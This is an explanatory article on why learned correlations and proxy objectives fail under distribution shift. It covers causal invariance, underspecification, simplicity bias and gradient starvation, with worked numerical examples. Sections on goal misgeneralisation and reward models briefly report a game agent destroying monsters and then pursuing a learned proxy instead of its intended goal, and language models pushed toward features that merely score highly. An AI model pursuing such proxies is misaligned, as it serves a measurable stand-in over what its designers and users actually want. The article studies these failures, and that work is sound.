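# When learned correlations fail to generalise, and why objectives built on them mislead

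## Correlations, proxies and changed conditions

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs in which a designer supplies examples and an algorithm searches for a rule that fits them. Spam filters are made this way, and so are language models, which first learn to predict the next word in very large amounts of text. The algorithm finds correlations. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use the word broadly, to mean that a change in one thing tends to coincide with a change in another, whatever the reason. Warm weather in Montréal, for example, correlates with full café terraces. In a narrower sense, a correlation is a number that measures the strength of such a relationship. The best known, Pearson's coefficient, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship.

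A correlation found in one body of data may not hold elsewhere. If it doesn't, a system that relies on it can do very badly in use after doing very well in tests. The same problem affects training objectives, because an objective is usually something measurable that has so far correlated with what the designer wants.

The target is what the designer wants the system to predict or achieve. A feature is any property of the input that the system can respond to, such as a colour, a word or the length of an answer. A proxy is something measurable that correlates with the target in the data so far and stands in for it, either because the designer chose it or because the system learned to rely on it in training.

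### Cows, camels and the ground under them

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a much-cited thought experiment in which someone trains an image classifier to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the classifier learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach.

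Suppose the training set holds 1,000 photographs: 475 of cows on grass, 25 of cows on sand, 475 of camels on sand and 25 of camels on grass. A rule that uses only the background, labelling grass "cow" and sand "camel", classifies 950 of them correctly. The table shows how the same rule performs on two other collections of the same size.

| Collection | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on sand | Camel on grass | Ground rule correct | Correlation of animal and ground |
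|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 475 | 25 | 475 | 25 | 95% | 0.9 |
| Evenly mixed | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 0 |
| Pairing reversed | 25 | 475 | 25 | 475 | 5% | −0.9 |

The rule does no better than a coin flip when the mix is even, and far worse when the pairing is reversed, because the ground and the animal are still strongly correlated but the correlation is the reverse of the one the rule relies on. A rule that used the animal's shape, and judged shape perfectly, would score 100% on every row.

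The training distribution is the pattern of frequencies behind the training examples, including how often cows appear, how often grass appears, and how often the two appear together. A distribution shift is a change in any of these frequencies between training and use. Every collection in the table contains 500 cows and 500 grassy pictures, and only the pairing differs, so counting animals and backgrounds separately would not reveal a shift.

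A low average error in training can hide groups of examples on which a rule always fails. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) group examples by each combination of label and incidental attribute, and look at the error in the worst group as well as the average error. The ground rule's average error in training is 5%, but its error is 100% on both cows on sand and camels on grass.

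The animal's shape is a causal feature here because it determines which label is right. The ground is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in training but does not determine it. Researchers use "spurious" more loosely. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. In 126 papers, a spurious correlation meant one that fails to generalise to new data, in 104 one that has no relevance to the task, in 80 one that does social or ethical harm, and in 53 one that a person would not use (a paper could count under several headings). Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past.

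For cows on grass, all these senses roughly agree. They differ in Bell and Wang's example of the moon, whose phase governs both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. The two therefore correlate, although neither causes the other. The correlation is spurious by the causal definition, but it is also dependable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well indefinitely. So it helps to keep the causal definition and treat whether a correlation will last as a separate question, which depends on where the correlation comes from.

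### What a good test score guarantees

Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when learning from examples works, offers a real guarantee. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, set out its assumptions. Every example, in training and afterwards, comes independently from one probability distribution, P. Nobody needs to know what P is, but it has to stay fixed. The risk R of a rule is its average error over everything P could produce. The empirical risk R_emp is its average error on the n examples actually at hand. For a fixed rule whose error on each example lies between 0 and 1, and any margin ε,

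probability that |R_emp − R| ≥ ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

With 1,000 photographs and a margin of five percentage points, the right-hand side is 2·exp(−5), or about 1.3%. With 10,000 photographs, it is less than one in a billion billion. So a measured accuracy of 95% is very probably close to the true accuracy, provided the next photographs come from the same source as the last ones.

The inequality applies only to a rule fixed before looking at the examples, whereas training chooses the rule by looking at them. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf illustrate the danger with a classifier that stores the label of every training example and gives the same default answer to everything else. It makes no errors in training, but in their example it is wrong half the time on new cases. Theorists deal with this by restricting which rules an algorithm may choose from. Practitioners usually hold back some examples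 as a test set, and the memorising classifier would do badly on it.

The ground rule passes the test because it relies on a correlation that holds in P, so it generalises to fresh photographs from P, as the theory predicts. This distinguishes a spurious feature from ordinary overfitting, in which a rule fits accidents of the particular sample. The usual way of building a test set ensures that the rule passes. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, researchers commonly shuffle their data at random before dividing it, which brings the training and test distributions closer together and discards any record of how the data differ between sources. If one country's cows stood on grass 80% of the time and another's 90%, that difference would be a clue that the background is unreliable, but shuffling removes it.

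The inequality does not apply to a different distribution Q, however large n is. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the risk under Q as the risk under P plus an extra term for the change in distribution. For the ground rule, the risk under P is 5 points. The extra term is 45 points when animals and ground mix evenly and 90 when the pairing reverses. Another million photographs from the same pastures and deserts would make the estimate of the risk under P more precise but would not change the extra term in either case.

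A better theorem could not close the gap without further assumptions either. Zhao gives a short proof for the case in which a system encounters a kind of input in use that was absent from its training. In the farm example, suppose the training set had 500 cows, all on grass, and 500 camels, all on sand. One client wants the animal named, and another wants the terrain named but writes "cow" for pasture and "camel" for desert. Both supply identical photographs with identical labels. For a new photograph of a cow on a beach, the two clients need opposite answers. Any algorithm that uses only the photographs and labels must give both clients the same answer, so it fails one of them. Choosing correctly for each client requires information about what the designer meant, or an assumption that substitutes for it.

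*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) contains a small artificial version of the problem for testing algorithms. Its three training environments link animal and background with probabilities of 95%, 97% and 99%, and the numbers that encode the background are a hundred times as large as those that encode the animal. The differences between environments might reveal that the background is unreliable, but they are slight, and the background is much more prominent than the animal.

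### How a useful correlation misleads

The simplest way for a learned correlation to fail is for the surroundings to change through no action of the system. A hospital buys a medical model trained on another hospital's records, a camera is moved to a new climate, or users start writing to a language model in a new style. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, uses "distribution shift" for the general case in which training and test data come from different distributions, and specialists subdivide it. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. Under concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes too. The cow photographs fit either description, depending on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, a cow on sand is still a cow, and only the mix has changed. If the input is the ground alone, the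 share of grassy pictures that show a cow drops from 95% to 50% or 5%, so the relation has changed, and a rule based on the ground can fail even though a rule based on shape still works.

A correlation can also mislead when conditions have not changed, if someone alters the indicator instead of using it to predict. Rolling out turf under a camel would make a rule that identifies animals by the ground beneath them label it a cow, though it is still a camel. Setting a variable from outside is called an intervention, and a correlation that is excellent for prediction may be worthless for working out what an intervention will do. The tides are a clearer example because their correlation with the brightness of the night is stable. An engineer who altered the tidal range by building a barrage would not change how bright the night is, however many centuries of records linked the two.

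Selection can also make a correlation fail. Suppose each photograph is scored by how green its ground is. Among ordinary pictures of animals, those with higher scores are more likely to show a cow. But the ten highest-scoring images in an archive of ten million will probably be golf courses, football pitches and pictures from a faulty camera. Nobody altered a photograph, but the search selected images with extreme scores, where the pattern among ordinary pictures is a poor guide. Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, covers both this case and the turf example.

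Working systems often combine these problems. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to gather apples in a simple game, using shields to protect itself from monsters. The training games were short, and monsters were nearly always present. In longer games the agent often changed these conditions itself by destroying all the monsters. It then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and gathered fewer apples as a result.

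### Learned proxies and proxy objectives

All 1,000 labels in the training set above are correct, but a system trained on them can still learn the ground rule as a proxy. Ye and colleagues explain that training minimises the average error regardless of which attributes are incidental, so the system tends to rely on a strongly correlated attribute that is easier to learn. Shah and colleagues describe the general condition as two settings of a model's parameters that both perform well on the training data but behave differently on other data. Correct feedback on the training data does not determine which setting the model ends up with. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) conclude in *You Are What You Eat* that ordinary testing is too weak for safety assurances about widely deployed general systems, since two networks with the same training performance may compute their answers in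 essentially different ways.

Suppose instead that, to save money, the designer has a program label every grassy photograph "cow" and every sandy one "camel". Of the 1,000 labels, 950 are still correct. But against these labels, a rule that looks only at the ground scores 100%, while a perfect judge of animals scores only 95%. The objective has itself become a proxy, and the better the system does on it, the more closely its answers follow the ground rather than the animal.

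The two faults can produce the same behaviour but need different repairs. If the labels are correct, adding thousands of photographs of cows on beaches pushes the model away from identifying animals by the ground, because that rule gets every one of those photographs wrong. But if a program assigns labels based on the ground, it labels the same photographs "camel", and adding them reinforces the error.

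Writers on AI safety draw the same distinction for systems that pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the term goal misspecification for a training objective that fails to capture what people intend, and goal misgeneralisation for a goal that looked right in training but proves wrong in use. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the objective is perfectly specified, and both problems can occur in the same system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a language model's aim of predicting the next word only partly aligns with the aim of giving people accurate, helpful information.

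Some systems contain both faults in sequence. Developers often train a reward model, a second model that learns from people's judgements to score responses, and then train the language model to score highly. Zhao stresses that people indicate only which of two responses is better, so the reward model has to infer why. Even if every judgement was sound, it may infer wrongly and give higher scores for a property that merely accompanied the better responses. That property is then a learned proxy. In the next stage, the reward model's score is the objective, and training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highly.

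## Which correlations survive a change of conditions

Some non-causal correlations are far more stable than others because of what produces them. The brightness of the night predicts the tides because both depend on the moon's orbit, which changes very little. Grass predicts the presence of cattle only because farmers graze them there, so that correlation would disappear if farmers moved all their cattle elsewhere.

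*Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) describes a rule for tracing correlations to their sources, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in a 1956 book. Suppose events A and B happen together more often than independent events would, so that p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B). Then either A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier event causes both. If the source is a common cause, A and B are independent among the cases where it occurred, and also among the cases where it did not. Reichenbach called this "screening off", meaning that someone who already knows whether the common cause occurred learns nothing more about B from learning about A. The rule does not cover correlations produced by the way cases were selected, which can appear in the data without existing in the wider population.

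### Causes, effects, shared causes and selection

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, sorted the columns of a health survey by their causal relation to diabetes. Past smoking raises the risk of diabetes, and diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure. A model could use either smoking or blood pressure to predict a diagnosis, but different changes in conditions would make each predictor less reliable.

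Past smoking is a cause of diabetes. If a second town has more former smokers, the share of them with diabetes should be the same as in the first, as long as smoking does the same damage there and the other risks match. The correlation coefficient may still change, because it also depends on how varied the population is, but the prediction for each person stays the same. A drug that protected former smokers from diabetes would remove the correlation.

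High blood pressure is an effect of diabetes, and how well it predicts diabetes can change even if the biology does not. Suppose 60% of people with diabetes have high blood pressure, against 30% of everyone else. In a town where 10% of people have diabetes, 18% of those with high blood pressure have diabetes. In a town where 20% do, the figure is 33%. If doctors began treating every diabetic's blood pressure early, high blood pressure could stop being a sign of diabetes. If instead a new diet spread diabetes among people who had never smoked, smoking history would become a worse guide to who has diabetes, but diabetes would still raise blood pressure.

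Reichenbach's example of a common cause is a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is therefore ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. A manager who hears that the leading lady is ill should put the chance that the leading man is also ill at 0.073/0.17, or 43%. This forecast is sound even though curing her would not help him.

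Forecasting his illness from hers works as long as the two keep eating together and the food stays about as risky. If they switch to separate restaurants with the same standards, each still falls ill on 17% of nights, but her illness no longer gives any information about his. If they keep eating together and bad food falls to 1% of nights, the chance that he is ill when she is drops to 15%, not far above his new overall rate of 11%.

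Some correlations fit the rule badly. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the centuries, so years with a high value of one tend to have a high value of the other, though nobody thinks they share a cause. Defenders of the rule reply that successive years are not independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the records do not show a correlation in Reichenbach's sense. According to the encyclopedia, this defence might also exclude the actors, since an illness can last more than a day. What matters to a forecaster is that the correlation will last only as long as both trends do.

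Selection can create a correlation between things that have no causal connection. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* uses the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose ear infections and throat infections each affect 10% of a town, independently, and the clinic sees everyone who has at least one of them and nobody else. Every patient without an ear infection then has a throat infection, but only 10% of patients with an ear infection do. In the town as a whole, 10% of people have a throat infection, whether or not they have an ear infection. Epidemiologists call this collider bias, because two causes meet in one effect, the visit to the clinic. Clinic staff could rely on the pattern until the clinic started accepting patients with hearing loss, some of whom would have neither infection.

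The same problem affected research on COVID-19. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) discusses data from a symptom-tracking app. Users who took ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely as other users to report an infection based on their symptoms. In an earlier, smaller extract of the data, the odds ratio had been above four. Among users who had taken a test, the drug instead looked mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that selection differed between these groups.

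A correlation that arises from how people were selected into the data can still improve predictions. A model built on London data to predict test results should also work well in north-east England if the same factors decide who gets tested there. It would do worse at predicting who in the general population has the disease.

### A regression with one cause and one effect

A small regression shows how much a non-causal feature can help, and how much it can hurt. Let Y be how ill a patient is, measured from the average. Let C be exposure to something that causes the illness, e everything else that affects it, and S the reading on a symptom scale:

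Y = C + e

S = sY + d

C and e each have variance 1, and d, the error in the reading, has variance 0.25. All three are independent and have mean zero. The number s is how strongly illness shows up in the reading, and s = 1 in training.

Least squares looks for the weights a and b that make aC + bS as close to Y as possible on average. At the best weights, the remaining error is uncorrelated with both predictors. Since C has variance 1, S has variance 2.25, the covariance of C and S is 1, and their covariances with Y are 1 and 2, this means

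a + b = 1

a + 2.25b = 2

so b = 0.8 and a = 0.2. The symptom gets four times the weight of the cause because it is the more precise guide: S misses Y by an error of variance 0.25, and C misses it by an error of variance 1. The combined rule misses by 0.2e − 0.8d, which has a mean squared error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. A rule that used C alone would have an error of 1. Nothing in the calculation depends on which feature is the cause.

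Now suppose the rule goes into use somewhere with a different s. A drug that suppresses the symptom would make s = 0. A hospital whose scale runs the other way, with high scores for healthy patients, would make s = −1. With the weights fixed, the error is

0.64(1 − s)² + (1 − 0.8s)² + 0.16.

| Value of s | C and S, weights from training | C alone | C and S, weights refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
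| 0.5 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 5.96 | 1 | 0.2 |

Guessing that every patient is average would give an error of 2, so at s = −1 the trained rule is about three times worse than having no information. The last column shows that the symptom is still just as informative there, but the rule applies the wrong sign to it.

As with the cow photographs, more training data from the same source would not help. If the variables are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated weight on S is about 0.4/√n, which is 0.04 with 100 patients and 0.0004 with a million. As n grows, the estimate converges to 0.8 and the error at s = −1 converges to 5.96.

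Different training data can help, depending on its mix of conditions. If half the training patients came from the hospital with the reversed scale, and nobody recorded which half, least squares would put weight 1 on C and 0 on S. If only a tenth came from that hospital, the weights would be about 0.6 and 0.5, and the error at s = −1 would be 3.1.

The error for C alone also stays at 1 only if the cause keeps affecting Y in the same way. Suppose s stays at 1 but the exposure becomes protective, so that Y = −C + e. The error for C alone rises to 5, while the rule that relies on the symptom has an error of only 0.36. The symptom is therefore the safer predictor when the causes of the illness change, although the cause is safer when the symptoms change.

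### Looking for relations that stay the same

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the stability of causal relations into a method for finding causes. It needs data from several environments, such as hospitals, periods or experimental conditions, with a record of which case came from which. The central assumption is that some set of predictors has the same relation to the target in all of them. In the linear version,

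Y = μ + γX + ε

holds in every environment with the same intercept μ and the same coefficients γ. The error ε has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the predictors in the set. The predictors themselves may vary in any way from one environment to the next.

The direct causes of Y form such a set if no environment alters Y directly or changes how its causes produce it, and if no unrecorded variable influences both Y and those causes. Peters and colleagues also describe extensions to non-linear relations and to some kinds of hidden variable, though the hidden-variable extensions are much harder to compute.

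The method tests whether the regression coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in every environment, for every subset of the candidate predictors, including the empty one. It rejects the subsets that fail and reports only the variables that appear in all the subsets that pass. With tests at the 5% level, the true set of causes passes at least 95% of the time. When it passes, every reported variable belongs to it, so the chance of reporting any false cause is at most 5%.

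The table applies the method to the regression above, using two environments and enough data for the tests to detect any difference.

| Predictors | Only s changes, from 1 to −1 | Only the variance of C changes, from 1 to 4 | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| C | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| S | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| C and S | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| **Reported as causes** | None | C | C |

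If only s changes, illness has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set passes and the method identifies no causes. Disturbing an effect of the target can rule that effect out as a cause, but it cannot identify the actual causes. The method also identifies no causes from a single environment, because the empty set always passes when there is nothing to compare.

If exposure becomes more varied, the empty set fails because illness becomes more varied too. S alone also fails, because its best weight rises from 0.89 to 0.95. The best weight for an imperfect reading depends on how much the illness varies, just as the meaning of high blood pressure depended on how common diabetes was in the town.

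The environments have to differ in ways that affect the target Y through its causes. For linear models with normal errors, Peters and colleagues prove that intervening separately on every variable except Y is enough. One extra environment that randomly disturbs all of those variables at once is also enough. In some causal structures, a single intervention on the right cause is enough. Nobody has to know which variables changed, but the division into environments must not depend on Y or its consequences, so sorting patients by how ill they are would not produce usable environments.

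The researchers tested the method on yeast, using activity levels for 6,170 genes in two environments: 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They checked each predicted cause against the strain lacking that gene, which they had left out of the analysis. The method named eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check, and six were right. One of the eight strongest correlations in ordinary yeast was right, as were two of the eight strongest in the pooled data. Random guesses are right about 9% of the time. Eight pairs is a small sample, and the researchers thought the data probably violated some of their assumptions, but looking for invariance worked much better here than relying on correlation.

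### What a search for causes throws away

In the middle column of the table, the rule that uses both C and S has an error of 0.2 in both environments. The method still selects only C, and a model using only C would have an error of 1. The method excludes S because C passes without it, even though S is stable and very useful. The method is designed to avoid identifying false causes, but the best stable predictor may include features that are not causes.

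Peters and colleagues looked for the causes of earning a degree in the records of 4,739 American school pupils, whom they divided by distance from the nearest four-year college. Of 8,192 possible subsets of predictors, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two variables, the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree, had effects that the method could distinguish from zero.

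Some writers hold that coping with new conditions requires causal knowledge. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) presents a theorem that any algorithm with guaranteed performance in new environments must implicitly encode causal structure. But the proof assumes that any feature with an unchanging relation to the target is a cause of it. The brightness of the night can have a stable relation to the tides without causing them, because both depend on the moon.

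There is a sound worst-case argument for using only causes. If s could take any value, then any weight on S, however small, would allow an unlimited error, and the safest choice would be C alone. Nastl and Hardt explain that this guarantee assumes that the data include all the direct causes, that the mechanism producing the target stays fixed, and that the changes in the features may be arbitrarily large.

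They then tested how well causal features predict under ordinary changes, by training models in some domains and testing them in others on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models restricted to causes, in both the original and the new domains. Adding known effects of the target to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. Algorithms designed to find stable relations, including invariant risk minimisation, did no better than standard models trained on the causal features.

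Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, dispute what these results show about causality. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many of the features labelled causal were among those whose relation to the target had shifted most, while many of the others had hardly shifted. This suggests that some labels were wrong or that some common causes were unrecorded, so the experiments may not have tested true causal predictors. If so, the results don't count against the theory, but a designer would face the same difficulty, because they would also have to pick the causes from expert opinion and whatever columns the data contain.

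Despite their dispute, the two sides agree that the size of the shift matters. Machlanski and colleagues ran a regression in which s was 1 in training, and the model with all the features predicted better than the model with only causal features when s stayed at 1, but worse when s became −1. They note that a small shift may not cancel the advantage of a non-causal feature, and Nastl and Hardt's simulations also needed a strong shift before causal features predicted better. In the example of the patients, dropping the symptom improves predictions only if s falls below about 0.32 or rises above about 1.93.

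## Why training settles on a proxy

In the regression on patients, least squares gave the symptom most of the weight because the symptom carried information that the cause lacked. Shape alone is enough to classify the cow photographs, yet networks trained on data like this often rely on the ground. This happens because more than one rule usually fits the data, and training reaches some of those rules much more easily than others.

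### Many rules fit the same data

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. For a chosen future date, an object is "grue" if someone observes it before that date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. If the 1,000 emeralds examined so far were all green, they were also all grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but they imply different colours for any emerald first dug up after the date. As *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains, this shows that a generalisation does not automatically gain support from its instances.

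How simple a rule looks depends on the vocabulary used to state it. "Grue" means green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise, so it seems more complicated than "green". But suppose "bleen" means blue if observed before that date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise, and could object that "green" is the word that depends on a date. A neural network has no words, but its design and starting weights make some rules much easier to express than others.

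D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, study the same problem in trained models. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease while almost everyone is still susceptible, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so case counts from that period can determine only this difference, not the individual values of β and D.

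If that rate is 0.1 a day, β could be 0.2 with D = 10, or 0.6 with D = 2. Both versions match the early counts, but the first predicts that 15% of the population will be ill at the peak and the second predicts 1.5%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. This method repeatedly adjusts the parameters a little in the direction that most reduces the error. Their forecast depended on the initial guess for D.

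Large networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets random elements of training such as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. When tested on pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, two copies typically disagreed on about half of them.

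They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Every version scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but some relied much more than others on which gender usually does a job, even when the rest of the sentence determined the answer. The correlation between the gender a version linked to each job and US employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

When a task is underspecified, training runs produce models that differ from one another. The patient example was not such a case, because every run with enough data would have given the symptom about the same weight. In an underspecified task, an equally accurate model without the fault may exist, but the usual test score cannot distinguish it from the faulty ones.

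### Simple features come first

When several features predict the label equally well, chance sometimes determines which one a network relies on, but in other cases almost every run favours the same one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly but differed in simplicity. They measured simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary between the two classes needs. For the simplest feature, positive examples lay on one side of zero and negative examples on the other, so one cut separated them. For a more complex feature, positive and negative examples alternated in five bands, which takes four cuts to separate.

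Networks trained on both kinds of feature used only the simple one. One test used 249 complex features and one simple feature. Scrambling all 249 complex features left the network's ranking of examples perfect, while scrambling the simple feature reduced it to chance. The networks did learn the complex features when the researchers removed the simple one.

The result was the same for images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck, with each digit always paired with the same type of vehicle. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% using only the vehicle.

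This bias can outweigh a difference in accuracy. In another dataset, a network could reach at most 95% accuracy using the simple feature, but 100% using any one of many seven-band features. Small networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%, and an extensive search over training settings did not change this.

These datasets were artificial, partly because features are hard to define in ordinary data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later gave a rigorous definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

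### How one feature stops another from being learned

Strength matters as well as simplicity, and logistic regression, one of the simplest trained classifiers, shows why. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let two features both reveal it perfectly, one of them three times as large as the other:

x₁ = 3y

x₂ = y

The model computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training reduces the loss log(1 + exp(−y × score)), which is small when the score is large and has the right sign. Each step of gradient descent adds to the two weights

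step size × q × (3, 1), where q = 1/(1 + exp(y × score)).

Here q is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. Every example pushes the weights in the same direction, so if they start at zero they stay in the ratio 3 to 1. The larger feature then has three times the size and three times the weight, so it contributes nine times as much to the score.

At the start q is 0.5, so one step of size 1 makes the weights 1.5 and 0.5. An example labelled +1 then scores 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. The table shows what happens if one feature reverses its relation to the label.

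| Example labelled +1 | From x₁ | From x₂ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 | Right |
| Only x₁ reversed | −4.5 | 0.5 | −4 | Wrong |
| Only x₂ reversed | 4.5 | −0.5 | 4 | Right |

The model assigns 98% probability to the wrong answer. More training moves all three scores further from zero. Yet a rule that used only x₂ would also have classified every training example correctly.

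The smaller feature does not catch up, because q falls from 0.5 to 0.007 after that first step, leaving hardly any error to drive further learning. After 100 steps the weight on x₂ is about 0.7, whereas without x₁ it would have reached about 4.6.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. In their version, the more frequent feature gets ahead. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) then proved in *Gradient Starvation* that when training links two features of unequal strength, making the stronger one even stronger weakens the trained network's response to the other. The proof covers two features and two classes, and it treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which is a good approximation only for very wide networks.

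A thought experiment about a chess book illustrates how training can settle on a proxy. In the book, a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the whole book by learning to follow the arrows. It then makes no errors from which it could learn chess, even though the book is full of information about chess.

An experiment with photographs of celebrities suggests that ordinary training leaves such information unused. The network had to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. An ordinary network was 94.6% accurate on average but only 40.4% accurate on its worst group, the blond men. Pezeshki and colleagues then used the same photographs but added a penalty that kept the network's outputs from growing too large, so that the error signal faded more slowly. Average accuracy fell to 91.6%, but accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2%.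 They had to tune four settings of the penalty for this task.

### Why a few exceptions may not help

The arrows in the chess book are never wrong, but 5% of the cow photographs break the pattern, so a rule based on shape is more accurate there than one based on the ground. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why training still relies on the ground in such cases, even when shape is just as simple a feature. They found two causes in linear classifiers.

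How much weight a model gives each feature depends partly on how often the two features agree. Early in training, all the photographs count about equally, and each weight moves in proportion to the average of label times feature. Suppose cow and grass count as +1, and camel and sand as −1. Shape always matches the label, so its average is 1. The ground matches in 95% of the photographs, so its average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and it starts with almost as much weight as the shape.

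Later steps correct this very slowly because the errors have become small. Under the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, the weight on the ground levels off at about 1.5, while the weight on shape grows with the logarithm of training time. The ground's weight is about 24% of the shape's after 1,000 units of time and still 11% after a million. At 24%, the classifier correctly identifies cows on ordinary sand, but it would misclassify a cow if the sand feature were more than about four times as strong as in training.

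The other cause is that larger collections contain harder examples. Separating all 1,000 animals by shape alone takes larger weights than separating only the 50 exceptions. A classifier can therefore have smaller weights overall if it uses the ground for the 950 ordinary photographs and shape mainly for the exceptions. A linear classifier trained for a long time tends towards the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin, so it ends up relying partly on the ground.

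Nagarajan and colleagues proved that linear classifiers on these easy tasks do not rely on the spurious feature when neither cause is present. To test the effect of frequency on neural networks, they duplicated the images that followed the pattern until these outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The resulting networks relied more on the spurious feature than networks trained on an even mix.

### A theorem about a shortcut and a harder rule

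LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved how completely a model can rely on a shortcut when the intended rule is more complex. Each example is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry alone gives any information about the label. The third entry is the spurious feature, which equals the label in a large majority of examples and its opposite in the rest. The remaining entries are random noise.

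The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a random batch of examples. Here, every batch is fresh. At the start, label times feature averages zero for each of the first two entries and close to 1 for the third, so the network's response to the third entry grows exponentially. Its response to XOR also grows, but from a much smaller start. By the time it could catch up, the network already classifies the majority correctly with a large margin, and the little error that remains there is too weak to drive the learning of XOR.

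According to the theorem, as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to 0% on the minority. This holds at the end of a training run that would have been long enough for the network to learn XOR if the third entry had been uninformative.

The theorem's main limitation is that it requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as d grows. It also applies only to training runs of a particular length, two-layer networks, two-valued entries, and a single spurious feature competing with a single intended rule.

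When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated networks with a larger, fixed minority, the networks learned XOR later in training and eventually classified both groups correctly. They still kept the spurious feature, with some neurons responding to XOR and others to the third entry. In a simplified calculation for one neuron, the response to XOR grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ),

where λ is the minority's share. The rate is 0.40 when λ is 10% and 0.09 when it is 1%, so with the rarer exceptions XOR takes more than four times as long to overtake the shortcut.

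### When the simpler rule is the intended one

The bias towards simple rules is also a common explanation of why neural networks generalise so well. A large network has enough parameters to memorise its training set, even one with random labels, yet networks trained on real labels usually do well on new examples from the same source. If gradient descent finds simple rules first, it can reach one that works before memorising the examples. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation also helps, because failing to learn the weaker features protects the network from overfitting if the strongest ones remain reliable in use. In the emerald example, the bias would favour "green" over "grue" for any learner for which green was the simpler idea.

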